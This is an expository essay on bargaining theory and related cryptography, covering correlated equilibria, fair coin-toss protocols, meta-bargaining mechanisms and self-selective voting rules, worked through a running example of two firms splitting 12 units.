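A device picks A, B or C with equal probability. It tells player 1 only whether it picked A, and player 2 only whether it picked C. Player 1 plays Bottom on hearing A and Top otherwise, and player 2 plays Right on hearing C and Left otherwise. The payoffs are (7, 2) under A, (6, 6) under B and (2, 7) under C, so each player averages 5, while no Nash equilibrium gives both players more than about 4.67. When player 1 hears "not A", player 2 is equally likely to play Left or Right, so Top is worth 4 on average and Bottom only 3.5. If the device announced B openly, player 1 would know that player 2 was going to play Left and would play Bottom to get 7.

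The firms have no use for secrecy, because no signal can make their payoffs add up to more than 12.

### When a lottery wastes value

The coin toss is efficient because (8, 4) and (6, 6) lie on a straight line of efficient outcomes, which also contains their midpoint. If the efficient outcomes curve outward instead, the midpoint falls inside the curve, and some certain outcome is better for both agents than the toss.

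Risk aversion produces a curve like this. Suppose two people are dividing $100, and each values a sum of money at its square root. One proposes $36 for herself and $64 for the other, for payoffs of (6, 8), and the other proposes the reverse, (8, 6). A fair coin flip between the proposals gives each of them 7 on average, equivalent to a certain $49. They could have had $50 each, so the flip wastes the equivalent of $1 per person. If the flip instead decided who got the whole $100, each would average 5, equivalent to a certain $25. A lottery wastes more when the proposals are further apart.

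The two people could look for a guaranteed outcome that both prefer to the coin toss. Such outcomes range from (7, 7.14) to (7.14, 7), which leaves them 0.14 to argue about instead of 2. Tossing a second coin to choose between the two ends of that range would waste almost nothing.

### A coin that neither side controls

The firms also need a coin that neither can rig. If they meet in person, each can secretly write down 0 or 1, then both can reveal their numbers at the same moment and count an even sum as heads. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery. If firm 1 picks its number at random, the sum is equally likely to be even or odd whatever firm 2 writes. Each firm can therefore guarantee a fair draw without trusting the other. For a one-in-three chance, they can choose from 0, 1 and 2 and use the remainder after dividing the sum by 3.

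Over a telephone one of them has to speak first, and the other can then pick the number that wins. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, solved this problem for a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who want to decide who gets the car. The simplest version uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse:

1. Alice picks a whole number x and sends Bob f(x). This commits her to x without revealing it.
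2. Bob guesses whether x is odd or even.
3. Alice reveals x, and Bob checks that it produces the f(x) she sent.

Bob wins if he guessed correctly. But f(x) mustn't give him any hint about whether x is odd or even, and Blum wasn't sure that functions this secure exist, so he based a second version on the difficulty of factoring. In this version, Bob multiplies two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and sends Alice the product n.

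In a small example, n is 3 × 7 = 21. Alice picks 2 and sends Bob its square, 4. The squares of 5, 16 and 19 also leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 21. A quick calculation puts 2 and 19 in one class and 5 and 16 in another, and Bob has to guess which class Alice's number belongs to. The 4 fits both classes, so it doesn't help him guess. Alice can cheat only by finding a number in the other class, such as 5. But anyone who knows both 2 and 5 can work out the factors of n, since 5 − 2 = 3 and 5 + 2 = 7. Blum proposed an n of 160 digits and assumed that a thousand supercomputers of the day couldn't factor it within five years.

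### Quitting before the end

Alice learns the result before Bob, so if she has lost she can hang up without revealing x. If Bob then tosses his own coin, Alice wins three times in four, because she wins the first toss half the time and the second toss in half of the remaining cases.

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no exchange of messages fully removes this advantage. Suppose a protocol takes r rounds, with one message each way per round, and two honest parties end up with the same result with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Then one party can shift the other's chance of heads at least

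ε / (4r + 1)

away from 1/2, just by choosing when to quit. If honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2 and the bound is 1/(8r + 2). That is 10 percentage points for a single round and 1.2 for ten.

The proof compares the results each party would settle on if the other quit at a given point. These two default results are independent before any messages and must match by the end, so they must become more closely matched somewhere in between, and a party can exploit that moment. It plays honestly up to that round and works out its own default result. If it likes the result, it sends one more message before quitting, and otherwise it quits at once. Cleve lists 4r strategies of this type, adds the strategy of quitting at the outset, and shows that their average bias is at least ε/(4r + 1), so at least one of them must achieve at least that much bias. Better encryption doesn't help, because quitting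 doesn't require breaking any codes.

More rounds reduce the bias. Cleve describes a protocol in which the parties toss many coins and take the majority. A quitter can affect only one coin, and that coin matters only if the rest are almost tied, so the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√r. A small bias hardly matters to the firms, since each percentage point moves only 0.02 units from one to the other.

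They could also agree that whoever quits loses. Wu, Asharov and Shi describe Blum's method with this rule in *A Complete Characterization of Game-Theoretically Fair, Multi-Party Coin Toss*. Each player commits to a bit, then both reveal their bits, and anyone who stops or reveals a bit that doesn't match their commitment loses. Cleve's theorem still holds, but a quitter can now bias the toss only against itself.

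This works for two players who want opposite results, but larger groups are harder to protect. Chung, Guo and colleagues (2018) showed in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* that if all players but one may conspire, no protocol can stop them from gaining, unless all but one of the players want the same result. Wu and colleagues found protocols that resist smaller conspiracies. For example, if two players want heads and two want tails, one from each side can toss on behalf of everyone, and no two of the four gain by working together. *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences* (Zhang and Wu, 2025) extends this work to players who don't simply want one particular result.

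### Who chooses the odds and the candidates

Even with a perfect coin, the firms have to agree on the options and the odds. If the Kalai–Smorodinsky split is chosen with probability q, firm 1 expects 6 + 2q and firm 2 expects 6 − 2q. If the firms may argue for any q from 0 to 1, the full 2 units are in dispute again.

Even odds treat the candidates alike, but they aren't neutral, because the result depends on how the firms count candidates. The egalitarian rule also gives (6, 6) in this problem. If firm 2 adds it as a third candidate and each rule gets an equal chance, the draw is worth (6.67, 5.33), so firm 2 gains a third of a unit by entering the same outcome twice.

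The firms can prevent this by giving each firm, rather than each rule, an equal chance. Under this procedure, called random dictatorship, each firm enters one proposal and a coin toss decides whose counts. Firm 1 now has no reason to enter (8, 4), because its proposal matters only if it wins the toss, and it gains nothing by moderating the proposal. It enters (12, 0), which leaves firm 2 no worse off than it would be under disagreement. Firm 2 enters (6, 6), the best it can get under its cap. The expected payoffs are (9, 3).

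Compared with the coin toss between the two solutions, open entry moves 2 units from firm 2 to firm 1, the same amount that was at stake in the choice between the solutions. Firm 1 would hold out for open entry and firm 2 for a shortlist.

In *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game*, Salamanca argues that conditional random dictatorship is fair because each side has the same chance to choose the outcome, which the others must find at least as good as no deal. In his example, an object is worth nothing to its seller and $10 to the only buyer. The seller would set the price at $10 and the buyer would set it at $0, so each expects to gain $5.

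But suppose the seller has to pay a 60 per cent tax on any income above $5. Selling at $10 now leaves the seller with $7, so the draw is worth $3.50 to the seller and $5 to the buyer. Trading at $5 for certain would give them $5 each. The draw wastes value because the tax bends the line of efficient outcomes, and the two dictators choose points on opposite sides of the bend.

Salamanca's remedy is to calculate what the draw would give without the bend, (5, 5), and keep that outcome because it is still possible with the tax. This relies on contraction independence, which also supports the Nash solution, and firm 2 could use the same condition to argue against (9, 3). Without the cap, firm 2 would enter (0, 12) and the draw would be worth (6, 6), which the firms can still reach with the cap. Random dictatorship therefore supports (9, 3) if the firms apply it to the problem with the cap and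 (6, 6) if they apply it to the problem without the cap, and they would disagree about which to use.

### Why the loser should accept the result

If the coin lands heads, firm 2 has a reason to accept 4 only if it expects firm 1 to demand 8.

In experiments, most people follow such signals. Forges and Ray describe an experiment by John Duffy and Nick Feltovich in which players followed about 75 per cent of recommendations when obeying was an equilibrium and 53 per cent when it wasn't. Players also need to understand what the signal means. In *Coordination via correlation* (2016), Duffy, Lai and Lim had people play the battle of the sexes with a random device, and more of them coordinated when the device's messages named actions than when it used codes.

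Losers are less willing to obey when they lose by a lot. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, ran six versions of the battle of the sexes in which a fair draw gave one player a larger sum M and the other a smaller sum n. The winners almost always obeyed. The losers disobeyed more often when the gap was wider or when n was smaller, although disobeying usually left both players with nothing. Their explanation is that people dislike being behind. If α measures the strength of this dislike, accepting is worth n − α(M − n) to the loser and refusing is worth 0. The loser accepts only if

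α < n / (M − n).

If the payoffs in the running example are sums of money, the limit on α is 1 for the (8, 4) split. The three economists cite an earlier estimate that about 90 per cent of people have an α of 1 or less. For (11, 1) the limit falls to 0.1. For (12, 0) it is 0, and firm 2 loses nothing by refusing even if it doesn't mind being behind. So if nobody enforces the draw, firm 1 has a reason to moderate its proposal after all.

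The timing of the draw matters too. Forges and Ray discuss a game in which player 1 can either end the game, which gives each player 3, or go on to a battle of the sexes with payoffs of (7, 2) and (2, 7). If the players toss a coin to choose between these outcomes before player 1 moves, and player 1 loses, player 1 ends the game, because 3 is better than 2. If they toss it only after player 1 has gone on, each expects 4.5, so player 1 is willing to go on. The parties should therefore give up their other options before they toss.

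Some draws work only if the players bind themselves beforehand. In another of Forges and Ray's examples, a device picks among payoffs of (3, 3), (7, 2) and (2, 7), which average 4 for each player, while the game's only equilibrium gives each 3. But a player who learns they are due 2 can get 4 by switching actions. In an experiment with similar games, fewer than 10 per cent of pairs committed to a device like this, although about 70 per cent of people accepted a matching lottery as an individual choice.

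Blum relied on a court to enforce the result. Alice and Bob sign their messages, and if one stops midway, the other can take the messages to a judge, who orders the one who stopped to finish. This requires a judge whose authority both already accept.

Programs can bind the firms without a judge. Both firms can submit the 8-and-4 program for the demand game, changed so that two copies demand the split the coin selects. Against any other program, it still demands 12. The loser can't back out after the toss because it has already submitted its program.

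Shared randomness also helps programs that predict each other by simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) proves that if such programs all have access to the same random sequence, they can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its threat value. Without a shared sequence, they cannot reach some of those payoffs.

Each firm still has to choose the coin program. Suppose firm 1 thinks that firm 2 has submitted either the coin program or one that gives in to a demand for 8. Submitting the coin program gives firm 1 an expected 7 in the first case and 0 in the second. Submitting a program that always demands 8 gives it 0 in the first case and 8 in the second. Firm 1 will therefore demand 8 if it thinks the chance that firm 2 gives in is more than 7/15.

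## Bargaining over which bargaining solution to use

The firms could use a procedure that works out a single split from both of their solutions, instead of tossing a coin between them. Game theorists call this meta-bargaining. Each agent names a bargaining solution instead of a payoff, and a mechanism (a fixed set of rules) turns the bargaining problem and the two solutions into an outcome. In *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012) credit Eric van Damme with introducing agents who bring different notions of fairness to the same problem.

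Agents tend to argue for the principle that favours them. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff (2019) describes a negotiation between his company and a partner 2,000 times its size, which eventually bought it. Together they could save $5 million by buying ingredients more cheaply, and the partner asked for 80 per cent of the savings. It argued that money mattered less to it, so it needed more to gain as much from the deal. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the partner, it would hardly miss the 80 per cent. The partner wanted equal gains, while Nalebuff's side wanted equal sacrifices.

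Nalebuff's distinction gives firm 1 another solution to name. He applies Nash's axioms to what each agent gives up relative to its maximum. When the efficient outcomes lie on a straight line, as in the running example, this picks the midpoint, (9, 3), where each firm gives up 3 units.

### Van Damme's mechanism

Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, reconciles the two named solutions by repeatedly removing outcomes from the problem:

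1. Each firm applies its own solution to the problem and claims the payoff that the solution gives it.
2. The mechanism removes every outcome in which a firm gets more than it claimed.
3. The firms apply the same solutions to the smaller problem, and the process repeats until their claims converge.

In symbols, S₁ = S, and Sₜ₊₁ contains the outcomes in Sₜ that give neither firm more than its claim at stage t.

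In the running example, suppose firm 1 names the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and firm 2 the Nash solution. Firm 1 claims 8 and firm 2 claims 6, so firm 1's maximum falls from 12 to 8. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gains are proportional to the maxima. If firm 1's maximum is c, then x/c = y/6 and x + y = 12, which gives

x = 12c / (c + 6).

Each claim becomes the next maximum:

| Stage | Firm 1's maximum | Firm 1's claim | Firm 2's claim |
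| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.86 | 6 |
| 3 | 6.86 | 6.4 | 6 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 6.19 | 6 |
| 5 | 6.19 | 6.10 | 6 |

Firm 1's claim approaches 6, so the result is (6, 6). Firm 2 never has to lower its claim because (6, 6) remains available at every stage, and the Nash solution, which satisfies contraction independence, keeps selecting it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, however, depends on the firms' maxima, and the mechanism lowers firm 1's maximum each time firm 1 makes a claim.

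The firms can foresee this when they decide what to name. If they consider only these two solutions, their payoffs are:

| | Firm 2 names Nash | Firm 2 names Kalai–Smorodinsky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm 1 names Nash | 6, 6 | 6, 4 |
| Firm 1 names Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6, 6 | 8, 4 |

Firm 2 gets 6 by naming Nash and 4 by naming Kalai–Smorodinsky, whatever firm 1 does. If both name Nash, neither firm gains by switching.

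### The theorem and its conditions

Van Damme admits only solutions that satisfy efficiency, symmetry, independence of units and risk sensitivity. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions share the first three as axioms. Risk sensitivity requires that an agent not lose when the other becomes more risk-averse. For example, two people who divide $100 and value money in proportion to the amount get $50 each. If one of them instead values a sum at its square root, the other's share rises to about $67 under the Nash solution and $62 under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

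*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* proves that the Nash solution is the only admissible solution that is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem. Whatever problem the agents face, if both name the Nash solution, neither can do better by naming another admissible solution. Kalai–Smorodinsky, by contrast, is not an equilibrium in the running example.

The conditions prevent firm 1 from naming a solution that gives it more than 6. Suppose it has claimed 8, so the maxima are now 8 for firm 1 and 6 for firm 2. When firm 1 gets 8, firm 2 can get 4, two thirds of its maximum. When firm 2 gets 6, firm 1 can get 6, three quarters of its maximum. If both fractions were two thirds, the problem would be symmetric apart from the units, and every admissible solution would give each firm five sixths of its maximum, which is 5 for firm 2.

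The actual problem differs from this symmetric one as if firm 1 had become more risk-averse, since a risk-averse agent values an intermediate outcome at a larger fraction of its best one. By risk sensitivity, firm 2 must therefore get at least 5, so firm 1 can claim at most 7. The same argument applies at every stage, and each time firm 1's claim must move at least halfway from its current maximum towards 6. If firm 1 named the equal-sacrifice split at each stage, starting with (9, 3), its claims would fall as slowly as this allows, to 9, 7.5, 6.75 and so on.

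Without the conditions, firm 1 could name a solution that always gave it everything. Firm 1 would then claim 12 at every stage while firm 2 claimed 6, and the claims would never converge. The symmetry condition excludes such a solution.

The conditions alone wouldn't settle the dispute. Van Damme proved that the outcomes admissible solutions pick in any one problem form a connected set. Since (6, 6) and (8, 4) are both in this set, every efficient split between them is too.

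Firm 1 can object that the mechanism assumes what it is supposed to show. The mechanism repeatedly removes options, which favours a solution that doesn't change when unchosen options are removed. This property, contraction independence, is the axiom that supporters of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution reject. Van Damme's paper partly answers the objection by showing that a much weaker axiom, recursivity, can replace contraction independence in singling out the Nash solution. But a firm that thinks its share should depend on its maximum still has a reason to reject a procedure that lowers that maximum whenever the firm makes a claim.

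### Raising the disagreement point instead

Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, change what happens if the agents disagree and leave the claims unchanged. Their Minimal Agreement Procedure improves the disagreement point at each stage, which leads to an efficient outcome.

Suppose the new disagreement point gives each firm the smaller of the amounts it would get under the two named solutions. Firm 1 gets at least 6 under either solution and firm 2 at least 4, so the point moves from (0, 0) to (6, 4). That leaves 2 units to divide, and either firm could receive both. The remaining problem is symmetric, so both solutions divide the 2 units equally, and the result is (7, 5).

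This is what the firms would get on average from a fair coin toss between the two solutions, but here neither firm has to accept a loss after the draw. It also doesn't matter which firm named which solution. If firm 1 named Nash and firm 2 named Kalai–Smorodinsky, the new disagreement point would again be (6, 4).

Firms gain from proposing extreme solutions under this procedure. If firm 1 proposes the equal-sacrifice split of (9, 3) instead of (8, 4), the new disagreement point is (6, 3) and the result is (7.5, 4.5), so firm 1 gains half a unit. When the efficient outcomes lie on a straight line, the procedure ends halfway between the two proposals, so each firm does best by proposing the split most favourable to itself that the rules allow. Van Damme's mechanism doesn't reward this, since a first claim of 9 leads to (6, 6) just as a claim of 8 does.

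*A Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Peris, Subiza and Marco, 1995) proposes a different compromise and identifies a set of axioms that characterises it.

### Repairs and rival mechanisms

Van Damme's mechanism can waste gains. If firm 1 names Nash and firm 2 names Kalai–Smorodinsky, they claim 6 and 4. The mechanism removes every outcome that gives either firm more than its claim, and the best remaining outcome, (6, 4), leaves 2 units unused. This never happens in equilibrium, because each firm has named the solution that is worse for it. But firms might sincerely favour those solutions, and they would then lose the 2 units because they were generous.

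Elisabeth Naeve-Steinweg treated the mechanism as a rule that assigns an outcome to every bargaining problem and every pair of solutions. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) pointed out that the mechanism isn't always efficient and offered a modified version with better properties that leads to the same conclusions, so it still favours the Nash solution.

Another way of shrinking the problem can favour the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If the firms removed outcomes from the middle of the range but kept each firm's maximum the same, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would still pick (8, 4), while the Nash solution could move from (6, 6) to the same point, as in firm 1's argument for individual monotonicity. This is only an illustration, but in 1988 Youngsub Chun modified the rules of van Damme's mechanism so that Kalai–Smorodinsky becomes the only solution that is an equilibrium in every problem.

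Chun's mechanism isn't always efficient either. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) presents a repaired version that keeps Chun's conclusion. The repairs therefore don't settle the firms' dispute, since each side now has an improved mechanism.

Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, also gave a variant of Chun's mechanism that supports only the egalitarian solution. That solution gives (6, 6) in the running example, but the result depends on the units. If we double the numbers representing firm 2's payoffs, each firm gains 8, which is (8, 4) in the old units. Firms using this mechanism would first have to agree on how to compare their payoffs, and that choice determines the split.

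The mechanism in Naeve-Steinweg's *The Averaging Mechanism* (1997) goes further in allowing self-serving proposals. It is based on step-by-step bargaining, and she proved that each agent's only dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other agent does, is to name the solution that gives itself everything. When both agents do so, the outcome is the discrete Raiffa solution, in which each agent receives half of the most it could still gain at each step.

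In the running example, the firms could gain at most 12 and 6, so the first step takes them to (6, 3). From there firm 1 could reach 9 and firm 2 could reach 6, so each could still gain 3. The second step gives each firm 1.5 more, which brings them to the efficient outcome (7.5, 4.5). Firm 2 does better here than under random dictatorship, where the expected outcome is (9, 3), because the Raiffa solution treats firm 2's best outcome as leaving firm 1 with 0 instead of 6.

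The restriction to admissible solutions is also avoidable. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, designed a game in which agents may name any bargaining solution and which still leads to the Nash solution. This answers the worry that van Damme's four conditions bias the result. The game also works for any number of players, whereas van Damme considered two. Trockel's result doesn't single out the Nash solution, however, because similar methods support its rivals. Trockel's *Unique Nash Implementation for a Class of Bargaining Solutions* constructs games with a single equilibrium for several bargaining solutions, including Kalai–Smorodinsky.

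Sometimes a single rule within a mechanism determines which solution it leads to. In *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014), players can revise their claims to reach a compromise or insist on them in a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. A player who claims too much weakens its bargaining position. The mechanism leads to the Nash solution if the rules allow no revisions, and to Kalai–Smorodinsky if they allow every revision. Firm 1 would therefore want revisions to be allowed and firm 2 would want claims to be final, with 2 units at stake.

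### Whether anything singles out a mechanism

The table shows each mechanism's split in the running example. Where a mechanism favours one solution, the split shown is the result if both firms name that solution.

| Mechanism | Solution it leads to | Split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Van Damme | Nash | (6, 6) |
| Trockel, any solution allowed | Nash | (6, 6) |
| Chun, original and repaired | Kalai–Smorodinsky | (8, 4) |
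| Naeve-Steinweg's variant of Chun | Egalitarian | (6, 6), depending on units |
| Anbarci and Yi, if the firms name Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash | Halfway between the two | (7, 5) |
| Naeve-Steinweg's averaging | Discrete Raiffa | (7.5, 4.5) |
| Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, no revisions | Nash | (6, 6) |
| Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, all revisions | Kalai–Smorodinsky | (8, 4) |

Each mechanism works like a bargaining solution, because it turns a bargaining problem into a split once the firms know how to play it. Firm 1 prefers Chun's mechanism to van Damme's by 2 units, as much as it prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to the Nash solution. Firm 2 has the opposite preference, also by 2 units, so the regress of stakes recurs at the level of mechanisms.

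The same thing happens in bankruptcy problems, where creditors claim more than the debtor can pay. The running example can be read as one, with 12 units available for creditors who are owed 12 and 6. Li and Ju (2023) designed one game that leads to equal payments, up to what each creditor is owed, and another that leads to equal losses. Those rules give (6, 6) and (9, 3) here. They then combined the two games into a third, which leads to the Talmud's division rule. That rule also gives (9, 3) here.

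A mechanism that worked without anyone knowing the payoffs could have an advantage over Van Damme's, which needs them because it applies the solutions to the feasible set itself. A mechanism implements a solution in Nash equilibrium if its fixed rules produce exactly the solution's outcomes in equilibrium, whatever the agents' preferences are. *Nash implementation and the bargaining problem* (Vartiainen, 2006) argues that, for two people sharing a cake, the smallest solution that is efficient, symmetric and implementable in this sense contains every efficient outcome that gives each agent at least half of its maximum. In the running example, firm 1 must get at least 6 and firm 2 at least 3, so every split from (6, 6) to (9, 3) remains. This leaves 3 units in dispute, more than the 2 that separate the firms' original solutions.

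Nalebuff's own remedy narrows the range further. He requires that a solution give the same outcome whether the agents reason about gains or about sacrifices. Together with his other axioms, this places the solution between the outcome that maximises the sum of payoffs, measured as fractions of each agent's maximum, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In the running example those limits are (6, 6) and (8, 4). This range excludes (9, 3) but does not settle the firms' original dispute. He reaches a single solution only by adding another axiom, and the choice of axiom determines which end of the range it is.

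People's choices don't point clearly to one principle either. Nalebuff cites an experiment by Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen in which pairs divided tokens worth more to one person than to the other. The results were closer to equal sacrifices than to equal gains. But in a game that Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf studied, eight of nine reported results were at or near equal gains.

A mechanism has a better claim if it describes constraints that the agents already face. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, studied economies in which agents may be able to impose an outcome that violates the social norm, but only at a cost. The outcome that is easiest to sustain as a norm everyone wants to follow depends on the assumptions about technology. It can be the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an equal split of the money or something else.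 If the firms belonged to such an economy, they could settle their dispute by finding out what it would cost each of them to depart from the norm. Two firms that have no norm yet, and can impose only disagreement on each other, don't have that information.

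## Rules that select themselves

Firm 1 prefers the mechanisms that lead to (8, 4) and firm 2 prefers those that lead to (6, 6), so the firms need a way to judge rules that doesn't depend on who gains. One candidate is consistency, meaning that a rule used to choose among rules should choose itself. Such a rule is called a fixed point. Firms that adopted one would choose the same rule at every higher level, so the regress would stop.

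The Nash solution passes this test in the running example. Suppose the firms can adopt the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or a lottery between the two with any odds. The expected payoffs then run from (6, 6) to (8, 4), and the product of the gains is largest at (6, 6), so the Nash solution selects itself. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects a lottery instead. The firms' maximum payoffs are now 8 and 6, and dividing the total of 12 in that proportion gives about (6.86, 5.14), which the firms get in expectation by adopting the Nash solution with probability 4/7.

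But firm 1 can easily find a rule that favours it and also selects itself. It could propose maximising x²y instead of xy. This gives (8, 4), with a value of 256, compared with 216 at (6, 6), and the rule selects itself over the Nash solution for the same reason that the Nash solution selected itself. With other weights, a rule that selects itself can give any efficient split up to (12, 0). Firm 2 can object that the weights favour firm 1 even when the firms' positions are symmetric, but that argument relies on symmetry, not consistency. Firm 1 can also reject the self-selection test, because a rule that maximises a fixed formula passes it by satisfying contraction independence, which firm 1 doesn't accept.

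### Koray's theorem

Voting theorists have studied the same test for groups. Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, describe a profile of 19 voters and four options:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | a, c, b, d |
| 4 | b, a, c, d |
| 5 | c, a, b, d |
| 6 | d, b, a, c |

Under plurality rule, d wins with six first places. If the top two options go to a runoff, c beats d by 13 votes to 6. The Borda rule, which here gives 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third, elects option a with 36 points. Option b wins under a Condorcet rule, which elects any option that beats each of the others head to head, though b beats a and c by only 10 votes to 9.

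The same people could also vote on which of the four rules to use. If they care only about the result, they rank the rules as they rank the winners, so the table stays the same with rule names in place of the letters. Plurality therefore elects plurality, the Borda rule elects the Borda rule, and the other two also elect themselves. Another level of voting would reproduce the same deadlock.

Whether a rule selects itself also depends on its rivals. If the choice is only between plurality and the runoff, 13 of the 19 voters prefer the runoff, so plurality does not select itself. The Borda rule can even select a dictatorship over itself. Suppose two voters rank five options a, b, c, d, e and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. The Borda rule elects b with 9 points to a's 8, while a dictatorship of the first voter would elect a. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, so a Borda vote between the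 two rules selects the dictatorship.

Semih Koray called a rule universally self-selective if it chooses itself for every set of rankings and against every finite list of rivals. If several rules would elect the same option, voters are indifferent between them, and the rule passes if it chooses itself under at least one way of breaking those ties. His theorem, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (2000), covers rules that always elect a single winner, treat all options alike and elect any option that everyone ranks first. When there are three or more options, such a rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is a dictatorship.

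Koray and Slinko's proof runs roughly as follows. Suppose a self-selective rule F elects x from the full list of options. Take any shorter list that still includes x, and for each other option on it, find a rival rule that elects that option from the full list. Voters rank F and these rivals exactly as they rank the options on the shorter list. F elects itself over the rivals, and its choice doesn't depend on what the options are called, so it must also elect x from the shorter list. Dropping losing options therefore never changes F's winner.

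It follows that F's choices between pairs of options can't run in a circle. If F picks x over y and y over z, it can't pick y or z from all three, so it picks x, and therefore also picks x over z. Now call a group decisive if F sides with it whenever everyone else prefers the other option. If the voters split into two camps, one camp or the other is decisive. Divide that camp into two parts, D and E, and suppose the rankings are

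- D: a, b, c
- E: b, c, a
- everyone else: c, a, b.

F picks b over c because D and E both prefer b to c. If F also picks b over a, E is decisive alone, since nobody else prefers b to a. Otherwise F picks a over b, and therefore a over c, so D is decisive alone. Either way the decisive group is smaller, and repeating the step leaves a single voter. A further argument shows that this voter always gets their way.

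Koray and Slinko think the test is too strict because a rule has to beat even ridiculous rivals that no society would consider. They let a constitution limit the rivals, for example to rules that always elect a Pareto-efficient option. With three or more voters, this adds only one new kind of self-selective rule, which names one voter and elects the efficient option that voter likes least. They point out that this rule depends on everyone's rankings and gives nobody an unfair advantage. It wouldn't suit two firms with opposed interests, though. The efficient split that firm 1 likes least is (6, 6), so naming firm 1 would amount to letting firm 2 choose.

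Voters might also care about rules for their own sake. Koray and Slinko mention work by Nicolas Houy in which people rank rules by intrinsic value, so someone may oppose a dictatorship that would benefit them. The deadlock depends on a link between levels that such preferences could break, but they could equally add disputes about principle to those about results.

### Self-stable majority rules

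A less demanding test is whether a group would use its current rule to adopt a different one. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a voting rule self-stable if the group would not. The rules they consider differ only in how many votes are needed to change the status quo, and members choose among them before knowing which changes will come up. Members still disagree about the rule because some expect to favour change more often than others.

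Take a group of five. Three members each support a typical change with probability 1/2, another supports it with probability 1/3 and the last with probability 1/5, all independently. A member gets 1 if a change it supports passes, −1 if a change it opposes passes and 0 if the status quo remains. The average payoffs are:

| Votes needed | Each of the three (1/2) | Member with 1/3 | Member with 1/5 | Who would vote to switch |
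| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.067 | −0.267 | −0.533 | all five, to 2 votes |
| 2 | 0.183 | −0.083 | −0.317 | two members, to 3 votes |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.058 | −0.075 | three members, to 2 votes |
| 4 | 0.067 | 0.050 | 0.017 | four members, to 3 votes |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | all five, to 4 votes |

No rule is self-stable, because each has enough opponents to overturn it. Starting from unanimity, the group would move to the four-vote rule and then to the three-vote rule. It would then alternate between the three-vote and two-vote rules, because three members can adopt the two-vote rule and the two cautious members can then reverse the change.

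Barbera and Jackson therefore also consider constitutions that have one rule for ordinary business and another for amendments. If amendments need four votes, the three-vote rule survives because only three members want to replace it, and the two-vote rule survives because only two members want to replace it. The group keeps whichever rule it started with. Self-stability explains why a group keeps a rule it already has, but not why a group without a rule would adopt that one.

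With two members, usually only unanimity passes the test. Suppose one member favours change more often than the other. If one vote is enough to change the rule, the more cautious member can use its vote to introduce unanimity and then refuse to go back. The two firms already need unanimity, since neither can bind the other, and having it as a first rule didn't settle how to divide the 12 units.

### How often the choice settles

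Koray's theorem concerns the worst case, over all rankings and all rivals. A group that considers only a few familiar rules may do better. In *On the stability of a triplet of scoring rules*, Diss and Merlin studied a menu of three rules for choosing among three options: plurality, the Borda rule and antiplurality, which elects the option that the fewest voters rank last. They called a menu stable if at least one of its rules selects itself. They estimated that this happens 84.5 per cent of the time when there are very many voters and each is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, an assumption called Impartial Culture.

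A companion paper, *On the stability of a scoring rules set under the IAC hypothesis*, assumes instead that every way of distributing the voters over the six rankings is equally likely. The result is almost the same, at 84.1 per cent.

But a group doesn't need a rule that selects itself. It needs only to reach a level at which every rule leads to the same option. Suppose five voters rank the options a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. Plurality and the Borda rule elect a, and antiplurality elects b, because nobody ranks b last. When the group votes on the rules, the five put antiplurality last and the two put it first. The five are indifferent between plurality and the Borda rule, so suppose that two of them put plurality first and three put the Borda rule first, while the other two voters rank plurality second. The results are:

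| Rule used to choose the rule | Rule it elects | Option that follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | Borda | a |
| Borda | Plurality | a |
| Antiplurality | Plurality | a |

No rule selects itself, but the group can stop here because every rule it could use gives outcome a. In this example, this holds however the indifferent voters break their ties.

With these three rules and a very large group, the choice can fail to settle only if the three rules elect three different options. Each rule then selects itself at every level, as in the case of the 19 voters. This happens about 1.8 per cent of the time under Impartial Culture and 1.2 per cent under the other assumption. The three rules initially disagree in about 46 per cent of cases, so a few extra levels of voting resolve nearly all of the disagreement. The same is true of small groups if they have an odd number of voters and each rule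 has a designated voter to break ties.

The high figure depends on the short menu, since a group that admits every possible rule will always find some rule that selects each option. The voters therefore need an earlier agreement about the menu, and they also need a majority. When the rules lead to only two options, more people prefer one than the other, and the larger group prevails at a higher level. The two firms disagree about every efficient split, so no level ever produces a majority.

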